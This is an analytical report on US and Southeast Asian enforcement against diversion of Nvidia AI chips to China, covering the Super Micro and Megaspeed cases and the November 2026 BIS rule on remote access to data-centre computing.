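The largest case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a sales manager named Steven Chang and a contractor named Willy Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

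One Southeast Asian company paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Alibaba denies receiving them.

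Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy and obstruction of justice. According to the indictment, he helped stage non-working servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. A count of the machines would have found nothing missing, so inspectors need to test that a server works and is the one the exporter sold.

Two other cases involve large quantities. Greg Lui, who owns a Californian computer company, allegedly used false paperwork to send servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling* reports that Haochun Hsu and his company admitted smuggling chips to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere, though not specifically through Southeast Asia.

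| Defendants | Alleged or admitted quantity | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Liaw and Chang | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million of them sent to China in spring 2025 | Sun pleaded guilty and awaits sentence in September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers, 2023–2024 | Arrested and charged in October 2026 |
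| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports, October 2024 to May 2025 | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |

Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026 but has reportedly been postponed to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The main export charge carries up to 20 years in prison, but actual sentences can be much shorter. In June 2026, a Californian court sentenced one defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

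A sale to an ordinary Thai or Malaysian buyer in 2024 was lawful unless the seller knew the servers were bound for China. Prosecutors therefore have to prove what people knew or where the servers went, and most of that evidence is abroad.

### How much these cases add up to

The three cases in the table give a rough minimum of about $970 million, counting the $510 million and the amounts for Lui and Hsu, though Hsu's group may have tried and failed to export some of its chips. The total is about $3 billion if everything the Southeast Asian buyer ordered went to China. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) refers to "billions of dollars' worth" of chips across six investigations and 17 defendants. None of these figures includes undetected smuggling.

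Sales figures for Singapore are also a poor guide to diversion. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers there, or 18% of its revenue, which led some American politicians to suspect large-scale diversion. But companies often use a Singapore office to pay for chips that go elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties*, customers based in the United States placed more than 99% of the orders for controlled data centre products that Nvidia billed to Singapore in the quarter to July 2025.

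Nvidia has described the diversion it knows about as insignificant, which is fair as a share of its sales. Its revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, so even $3 billion of diversion over two years would be about 1%. But Patel reports that Nvidia also says it cannot see diversion after hardware leaves authorised channels, so the total may be much larger than the amount it knows about.

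A small share of Nvidia's sales could also give one Chinese developer a lot of computing power. At an assumed $33,000 per H100, including its share of the server, the $510 million of servers would contain about 15,000 chips. Running them for six months at 40% of their peak speed would give about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 10²⁶ threshold at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. This only indicates the scale, because the actual shipments may have gone to several buyers and probably included other chips.

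### Fraud charges in Singapore

Singapore does not enforce what it calls "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* adds that no Singaporean rule bars companies from transferring AI chips to firms abroad. Someone who ships a server containing them from Singapore to China may therefore break American law without breaking Singapore's. But lying to the company that sold the server is a crime in Singapore, and prosecutors there have brought cases on that basis.

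The prosecutors' main case concerns the Aperia Group, a Singaporean cloud business. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three of its managers told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. The servers went on to Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, and probably contained chips subject to US export controls.

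A fourth defendant, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. He allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out. A rental business is a convenient cover story because it explains why a company with no AI products of its own wants so many chips.

Police charged three people in February 2025 and a fourth in April 2026. In July 2026 they added charges against all four and charged four companies. They also froze the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. The former chief executive, Alan Wei, and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge. Their lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said the sales had to comply with the rules of several countries.

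CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi Bingzhe faces 41 charges over alleged money laundering by two companies he helped run. According to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*, those companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. At eight chips a server, that would be about 7,300 chips. Singapore has now charged five people and six companies, and the fraud offences carry up to 20 years in prison.

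To win this case, prosecutors have to prove that the buyers lied about who would use the servers. They don't have to show that any chips reached China. The suppliers' emails and Aperia's sales records may be enough to prove the lie, which makes fraud easier to prosecute than illegal re-export. A fraud charge would not help against a buyer who told the supplier the truth and rented the chips to a Chinese company.

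### Megaspeed and its largest customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rented chips to Chinese companies. It became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within about two years, and US authorities suspect it also diverted chips to China. Its reported dealings with Alibaba show how many companies can stand between a chip's designer and its user.

UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba, through subsidiaries, lent money to Megaspeed in June 2024 and remains its largest customer. Megaspeed used its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to buy nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to a New York Times report cited in International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International*. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* cites trade records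 of more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025.

| Party | Reported role | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designed the chips and had Megaspeed as a cloud partner | How well it checked Megaspeed's ownership and customers |
| Server makers | Built the servers; Singapore police have sought information about Super Micro's role | Which company supplied which servers |
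| Speedmatrix | Bought and imported the chips | Whether all of them stayed in Malaysia |
| Bridge Data Centres | Set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site | How much of it Megaspeed used |
| Megaspeed | Rents out the computing power | Who controls it |
| Alibaba | Rents computing power and lent Megaspeed money | Which chips it uses, and for what |
| Alibaba's own customers | May use models or services that run on the chips | Who they are |

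The rental was probably lawful when the companies arranged it, because the chips could go to Malaysia without a licence and Alibaba received only computing time. The main doubt comes from the headquarters test. If Alibaba's loan paid for servers that Megaspeed then reserved for Alibaba, American officials could argue that the servers were intended for Alibaba from the start. It is unclear what Megaspeed bought with the loan.

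Critics of the Commerce Department have mostly objected that it allowed such rentals. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 15 November 2026, citing reports that Alibaba and TikTok's developer, ByteDance, had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that she complained the department still allowed this despite warnings. BIS announced its remote-access rule the day after her letter.

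Another rental deal was still being prepared when the rule appeared. The New York Times described a Malaysian data centre, A201, that was due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, A201's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now run. The newspaper also reported allegations that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China.

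Agreeing to rent out A201's computing power was probably lawful too, for the same reasons. But suppliers that know about the Chinese tenant will probably now need a licence to supply chips for the building. About 760 H100s, which cost roughly $25 million with their servers, would exceed the November rule's threshold.

### Who controlled Megaspeed

The legality of Megaspeed's purchases depends more on its ownership than on its rental business. If its ultimate parent was in China, the headquarters test applied to every advanced chip it bought.

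Until March 2023 Megaspeed was called 7Road International, which is also the name of a gaming company in Shenzhen. Senator Tom Cotton has described Megaspeed as a spin-off from a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed's owners and operations were entirely outside China and that it had no Chinese shareholders.

The limited evidence in business filings supports Nvidia's account. A Singapore company called Swiftdata, formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both. But those two people may not own Swiftdata or run either company.

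According to media reports, Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in late 2023. But the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as its chief executive, chairperson and one of its "key controllers" at the time police interviewed her in June 2025. The police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. A supplier that checked only the officers listed in the company's filings would not have found her. The filings are therefore weak evidence that Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, though her role does not establish that it had one.

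Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose nearly as much. It reported spending only $844,555 in cash on investment in 2024, which suggests that it acquired most of its equipment on credit or under leases. A lender that is also Megaspeed's largest customer could have considerable influence over it without owning any shares, but the headquarters test covers only parent companies, not creditors.

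### What investigators have established

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. On 24 June, BIS agents carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed with the company's consent and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments described these events in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 but announced no charges.

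Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it. He also asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix, according to the conservative site RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* reports Bloomberg's estimate that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The estimate includes the five months after the ban but does not give a separate figure for them.

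BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that Commerce had not acted. By the time BIS listed Megaspeed, the company had been under investigation for about two years, and most of the reported imports had taken place.

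BIS listed Megaspeed citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The list also includes Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will take legal action to defend itself.

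Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no illicit transfers. Nvidia said the same month that its own review had found no evidence of diversion. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, since a supplier can distrust a customer without evidence that chips are missing. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to review its processors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*.

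By early December 2026, the public evidence showed that Megaspeed had bought a very large number of chips and rented computing power to Chinese companies, but not that it had sent chips to China. The rentals may explain much of what made investigators suspicious, because a company serving Chinese tenants would have the same rapid growth, Chinese money and unfamiliar name as a smuggler.

Nvidia's board is also investigating whether foreign intelligence targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which China denies, and the US Attorney General has said investigators have not reached a conclusion. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*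 (2026).

Being on the Entity List will make it harder for Megaspeed to get spare parts, but it may affect the company's plans more than the servers it already has. MSFusion, another listed company linked to Megaspeed, was buying 52.54 acres in the Malaysian state of Johor for a data centre. It received a default notice for 225.9 million ringgit in August 2026 and paid the balance by 9 September. MSFusion now has the land, but as a listed company it is unlikely to get American chips for the data centre.

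### Malaysia and Singapore as investigators

Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, without a request from another country. Police suspect that companies made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. To prove it, they need to know whether the servers later left Malaysia, which they cannot learn from Singapore's records.

Singapore's authorities asked for information from the United States and the destination countries. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro gave only limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little help. In February 2026 police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for misleading them, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The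 police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

American politicians have accused Singapore of doing too little about diversion, but in this case Singapore says it was waiting for the United States. The Justice Department may have had good reasons to hold back, such as protecting its own criminal investigation. The delay shows how a case can stall when the servers, the seller's records and the suspects are in different countries.

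Malaysia has done less about Megaspeed. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that the government had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix because nobody had presented evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. He said officials would assess credible evidence or a formal foreign request. His statement seems to conflict with Megaspeed's claim that his ministry had inspected its sites, although the ministry could have visited without opening an investigation. The Business Times asked the ministry about those visits but had received no answer by publication.

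Since 2025 Malaysia has required permits to export advanced American AI chips, so it can enforce its own law against smugglers. It has also announced a disclosure scheme covering chip imports and power use.

Comparing imports with power use could reveal missing servers. If Speedmatrix spent $2 billion on H100s at $33,000 each, it would have about 60,000 chips in 7,500 servers. At 10 kilowatts a server, they would draw about 75 megawatts before cooling. The operator of a site that drew only 20 megawatts would need to explain where the other servers were, though some might be in storage or waiting to be installed.

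Power use would reveal much less about a rental. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that it had reassigned the 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed to another cloud provider, Zenlayer. A hall of that size can draw the same power whichever company runs it and whoever rents the chips. An export permit rule also does not give Malaysian officials the cloud provider's customer records.

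## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Until 19 November 2026, a Malaysian company could usually buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company without breaking US law. The rule that took effect that day restricts such rentals by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. Its main provision, Section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows is providing a lot of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. A second provision requires a licence for most shipments to five countries, and a third tightens the rules for factories that make chips for foreign designers.

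The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), BIS used an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual advance notice and comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

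### The 12 million TPP threshold

Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The table uses TPP figures from National Law Review.

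| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The B300 is the processor in Nvidia's current GB300 systems. Four racks of 72 exceed the threshold and three do not. (Harithas used a slightly higher rating of about 60,000 TPP, which would put the threshold at about 200 processors.)

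TPP measures how fast chips can work, so the threshold limits how much computing power customers can use at once, not how long they use it. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a whole year without taking the data centre over the limit. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform:

757 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

At that rate, reaching the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights would take more than ten years. The 2026 rule's threshold is therefore low enough to keep a Chinese company from training one of the largest models at a single data centre, but it leaves enough computing power to adapt an existing model or run a finished one for many users.

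The size of the shipment doesn't matter. If a data centre in Japan has 20,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen, its supplier would need a licence to send it one more server, apparently even if that server were for a Japanese bank. A data centre that expects to keep buying American chips therefore has a strong reason to turn away large Chinese customers.

BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centres". These are separate sites that a network connects so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The link can be digital, so the sites need not be on the same campus. Suppose a provider rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies in Tokyo and another 500 in Osaka:

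- If the sites are unlinked, each provides 500 × 15,832 = 7.9 million TPP. Both are below the threshold, so suppliers need no licence under Section 744.24.
- If the sites are linked, together they provide 15.8 million TPP. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to either one.

Providers might respond by separating their sites, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to keep the computing power for customers from D:5 countries separate from the rest. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and have 7,000 in total, with no provider above the limit. This arrangement would work for running finished models, because different sites can answer different requests, but much less well for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the customer connected the sites itself, BIS might consider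 them linked, but each provider might not know about the others.

Law firms disagree on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to computing power for "a" company, while WilmerHale counts what all the covered companies receive. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s at one site, their combined 12.7 million TPP would put the data centre over the limit only on WilmerHale's reading. That reading seems more likely because the Bureau of Industry and Security's official summary refers to supplying "companies" in the plural.

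### Finding out who the computing is for

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a company from a D:5 country. "To" covers a Chinese company that rents chips itself, including through a foreign subsidiary. "For" extends the rule to some work by intermediaries. Holland & Knight quote the rule's preamble as including a customer from outside the D:5 countries that trains "SI models" for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides them to that company. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the rule's term for AI.

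Suppose a Singaporean software company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and trains a model for a manufacturer in Shenzhen. Although the data centre's customer is Singaporean, the computing is for a Chinese company, so the data centre's suppliers need a licence if they know about the arrangement. It is less clear what happens if the software company does nearly all its work for Japanese clients but also sells a finished model to one Chinese client. BIS could count all 1,000 chips or only those that serve the Chinese client, which would decide whether the data centre is over the limit.

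Under Note 3 to the section, a supplier is expected to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can proceed without a licence if it first resolves the red flag, perhaps by obtaining the missing ownership records. The presumption applies even if the data centre has a good reason for not answering, such as a confidentiality agreement with its customers.

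The ownership question is broader than the basic test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese investor might own 30% of a Singaporean company and have the right to appoint its chief executive. The company would have no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but the investor might control it. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the rule as covering companies owned or controlled by people or companies in D:5 countries. On a narrower reading, the supplier must find out about the investor but may not need a licence. Alibaba's loan to Megaspeed raises a similar question about influence without ownership.

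### New tenants, existing tenants and recommender systems

A data centre can comply with the rule when it buys chips and then take on a large Chinese customer a year later. BIS treats that change as an in-country transfer, so whoever holds the chips must get a licence first, even if they were not a party to the original sale. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement in writing. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts can normally be exempt from the EAR, but suppliers cannot rely on that exemption if they know of a prohibited use.

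Data centres that were already over the threshold when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue the service without one, they "face future export restrictions", but the rule does not order them to switch off the chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence by the deadline. An operator with a five-year contract to serve a Chinese company may therefore have to choose between breaking the contract and risking its supply of chips.

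BIS exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or other content to show a user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Online shops and social media companies could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP without triggering the licence requirement, provided the supplier reports the customer, the computing power and its own checks to BIS. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify.

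This exemption will be difficult to police because the same chips can do both kinds of work. A Chinese social media company could use 2,000 H100s to rank videos during the day and to train a language model at night. In both cases, the data centre's operator would see the same customer and an inspector would find the same servers. The drafting is also inconsistent. Katten point out that, under the preamble, data centres serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, but the regulation itself exempts them. A regulation's text normally prevails over its preamble, but Katten advise companies to confirm that they can use the exemption before relying on it.

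### Five more countries that need licences

The second main provision requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers each application's effect on national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

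No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An alert in the National Law Review lists what the reports cover: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The supplier must file by the first business day of the following month. A server maker that delivers 2,000 chips to Microsoft in Johor on 30 March would have a day or two to report them.

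BIS will learn from these reports where American companies are putting chips in the five countries, but probably not who rents them, since tenants do not usually count as end users. The exemption covers only the new destination requirement, so an American cloud provider in Johor that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP still comes under Section 744.24.

Legal 500 count about 45 countries where suppliers now need a licence for any buyer without an exemption, up from about 40. Together with the rules already in force, the new requirement produces these tiers:

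| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips | BIS's review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including Japan and most of Europe | Not needed on grounds of destination | Does not apply |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Needed, except for US-headquartered recipients with monthly reports | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Needed, except for preapproved recipients | Presumption of approval |
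| Other D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | Needed | Presumption of approval |
| D:5 countries and Macau | Needed | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review of some less powerful chips for China and Macau |

The headquarters test and Section 744.24 apply on top of these tiers.

On paper, the combination now gives a Singaporean company a less favourable review than a Vietnamese one, although Vietnam is in Country Group D and Singapore is not. The policy for Chinese companies also depends on where they want the chips and whether they want to own them. BIS's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of H200 sales to China but keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. A Shenzhen company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in China than for its own data centre in Kuala Lumpur. If it rents H200s from a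 Malaysian company instead, BIS reviews the supplier's application case by case.

BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Smuggling cases in American and Singaporean courts support that judgement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but are not evidence about Brazil. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted that controls on Southeast Asia might push smuggling towards Latin America and India. That would be a reason to act early in Brazil, but it would apply equally to India, which BIS left out. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so BIS can respond if smugglers move, though probably only after some chips have been smuggled.

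BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion of the rule with consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. This could give Malaysia, which had not opened an investigation into Megaspeed's subsidiary, a reason to act. Renting computing power to a Chinese company may not break Malaysian law, but the United States could still penalise Malaysia's exports if its government allows it.

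The exemption for American companies is based on the assumption that they are less likely to divert chips. This is reasonable for a large cloud provider with a lot to lose in the United States, but less so for a small company, as the charges against Greg Lui in California suggest. A smuggler could register a company in California and give it a real office there. BIS would at least learn the company's name and purchases from the monthly reports, information it did not get for most earlier sales to the region.

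### Whether export law covers rented computing

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies relied on that advice to build cloud businesses. The new rule only narrows the advice, so an ordinary web hosting company still doesn't need a licence to serve a customer in Shanghai.

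WilmerHale doubts whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, gives BIS all the power it is now using. It points out that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to technology that foreign adversaries use through cloud services. That support suggests BIS lacked this power, but BIS may have wanted Congress to confirm a power it believed it had. Agencies sometimes do this because a clear statute is easier to defend in court.

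BIS's legal position is strongest when a data centre comes under the rule because a supplier is sending it new chips. The licence then covers a physical export, and BIS has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with them. Its position is weaker when a Chinese tenant starts using chips that are already in place, because no hardware changes hands. But the EAR defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, which gives BIS a textual basis for requiring a licence.

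The 90-day deadline is the most legally doubtful part of the rule, because a data centre that keeps serving the same Chinese customer has not exported, transferred or changed anything. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which EAR prohibition the data centre would be breaking. The threatened penalty may be easier to justify than the licence requirement, because BIS can restrict future shipments to the data centre without claiming that the existing service is illegal.

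A court may not settle these questions soon, because the 2018 law exempts BIS's rules from most of the procedures that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. The dispute might first reach a judge when BIS tries to penalise a data centre. Many operators will probably comply or drop their Chinese customers before then, since they would lose more without access to Nvidia's chips than they would gain by winning the case.

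### What BIS says the older rules already covered

BIS also claims that some of these rentals already broke the 2023 headquarters test in Section 744.23, which covers chips "for an entity" from China. In the new preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says the test was never limited to chips delivered to such a company. BIS says it also covers chips that the Chinese company bought directly or indirectly for someone else to hold, and chips in a data centre where the company was the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

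The older requirement, as BIS reads it, uses a share of the data centre's computing power, while the new one uses an absolute amount. They can therefore give different answers:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Older rule, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | Licence needed: 67% of computing power | No licence: 6.3 million TPP |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No licence: 10% | Licence needed: 15.8 million TPP |
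| 10,000 | 6,000 | Licence needed: 60% | Licence needed: 95 million TPP |

Staying below 12 million TPP is therefore not enough to protect a small data centre that mostly serves a Chinese company. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia seems to have had the older test in mind. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could follow that instruction by renting only 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still exceed the new threshold more than sixfold.

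BIS's claim about purchases is fairly persuasive, because servers that a Chinese company pays for are naturally "for" that company, whoever holds them. Its claim about majority use is much weaker. The 2023 text does not mention remote users or a 50% test, and BIS had not withdrawn its advice that computing services were outside the EAR.

BIS's guidance of May 2025 also suggests that it understood the law differently then. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies at foreign data centres as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence uses. If majority rentals by Chinese companies already needed a licence whatever their purpose, the guidance was an obvious place to say so, and BIS did not. BIS could reply that the guidance dealt with a different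 provision and did not limit Section 744.23.

National Law Review calls BIS's new reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments contestable. The dispute matters because BIS says companies that broke the older requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A company that discloses can usually hope for a lower penalty, but it would also give BIS evidence of conduct that may have been legal. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before disclosing. Under BIS's reading, a Megaspeed rental that looked lawful could be a violation, but only if Alibaba was behind the purchase of the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

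### The work for suppliers and the chances of detection

Suppliers object that they have to investigate companies they have no contract with. A server maker selling to a Japanese data centre needs to know about the data centre's tenants, the tenants' owners and sometimes the tenants' clients. A data centre may not want to give its customer list to a supplier that also sells to its competitors or runs its own cloud business. Small suppliers have the same duty as Nvidia but much less power to insist on an answer.

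Katten recommend that data centres ban resale to D:5 companies in their contracts, keep the right to audit and suspend customers, and track how much computing power each customer group uses across linked sites. They also advise banks to check for export control problems before lending to a data centre, because one that loses its chip supply or main tenant could be unable to repay.

BIS can reply that only these companies can do the checks. It cannot question every tenant in every foreign data centre, but a data centre's operator already knows who pays for its services and how many chips they use. The threshold also means that suppliers don't need a licence when only small Chinese customers are involved, although they still have to check that the data centre is below it. The checks are most burdensome when ownership is obscure, which is also when the risk is greatest.

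The main weakness is how little BIS itself will learn, because the rule does not require data centres to send it regular customer lists. The diffusion rule would have required such lists from national operators. Under the new rule, suppliers keep their records and produce them if BIS asks. BIS will receive licence applications, reports on recommender systems and monthly reports on American companies in the five countries, but none of these would reveal a German data centre that quietly takes on a large Chinese tenant.

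The supplier may not find out either, because it has to check before each sale and the tenant may arrive afterwards. A data centre that buys new chips every few months will face repeated questions, and lying to a supplier would put its future purchases at risk. If it has all the chips it needs, it may not be asked again. BIS would then depend on a former employee, an intelligence report, a journalist or a competitor to learn about the tenant. BIS needs less proof to cut off supplies than to prosecute. It can act on suspicion by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that the company needs a licence for a particular customer or destination.

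The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies can also rent chips there. National Law Review explains that chips installed in the country have not been exported. Section 744.24 would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia. This gap may be deliberate, because American officials can demand records from a data centre in Virginia far more easily than from one in Johor. But if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, the location of the chips should not matter.

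It is too early to measure the rule's effects on Chinese AI companies, but *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports several analysts' views. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expects higher costs and slower innovation for these companies, but says Chinese chipmakers now have the whole domestic market. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and Chinese chipmakers have not kept up with demand, though this could change in 2027. If he is right, the rule will have its greatest effect in the next year or two.

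### Congress and the defence bill

The Remote Access Security Act would directly address the doubt about BIS's authority. It had some support from both parties but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress or put similar language into other legislation.

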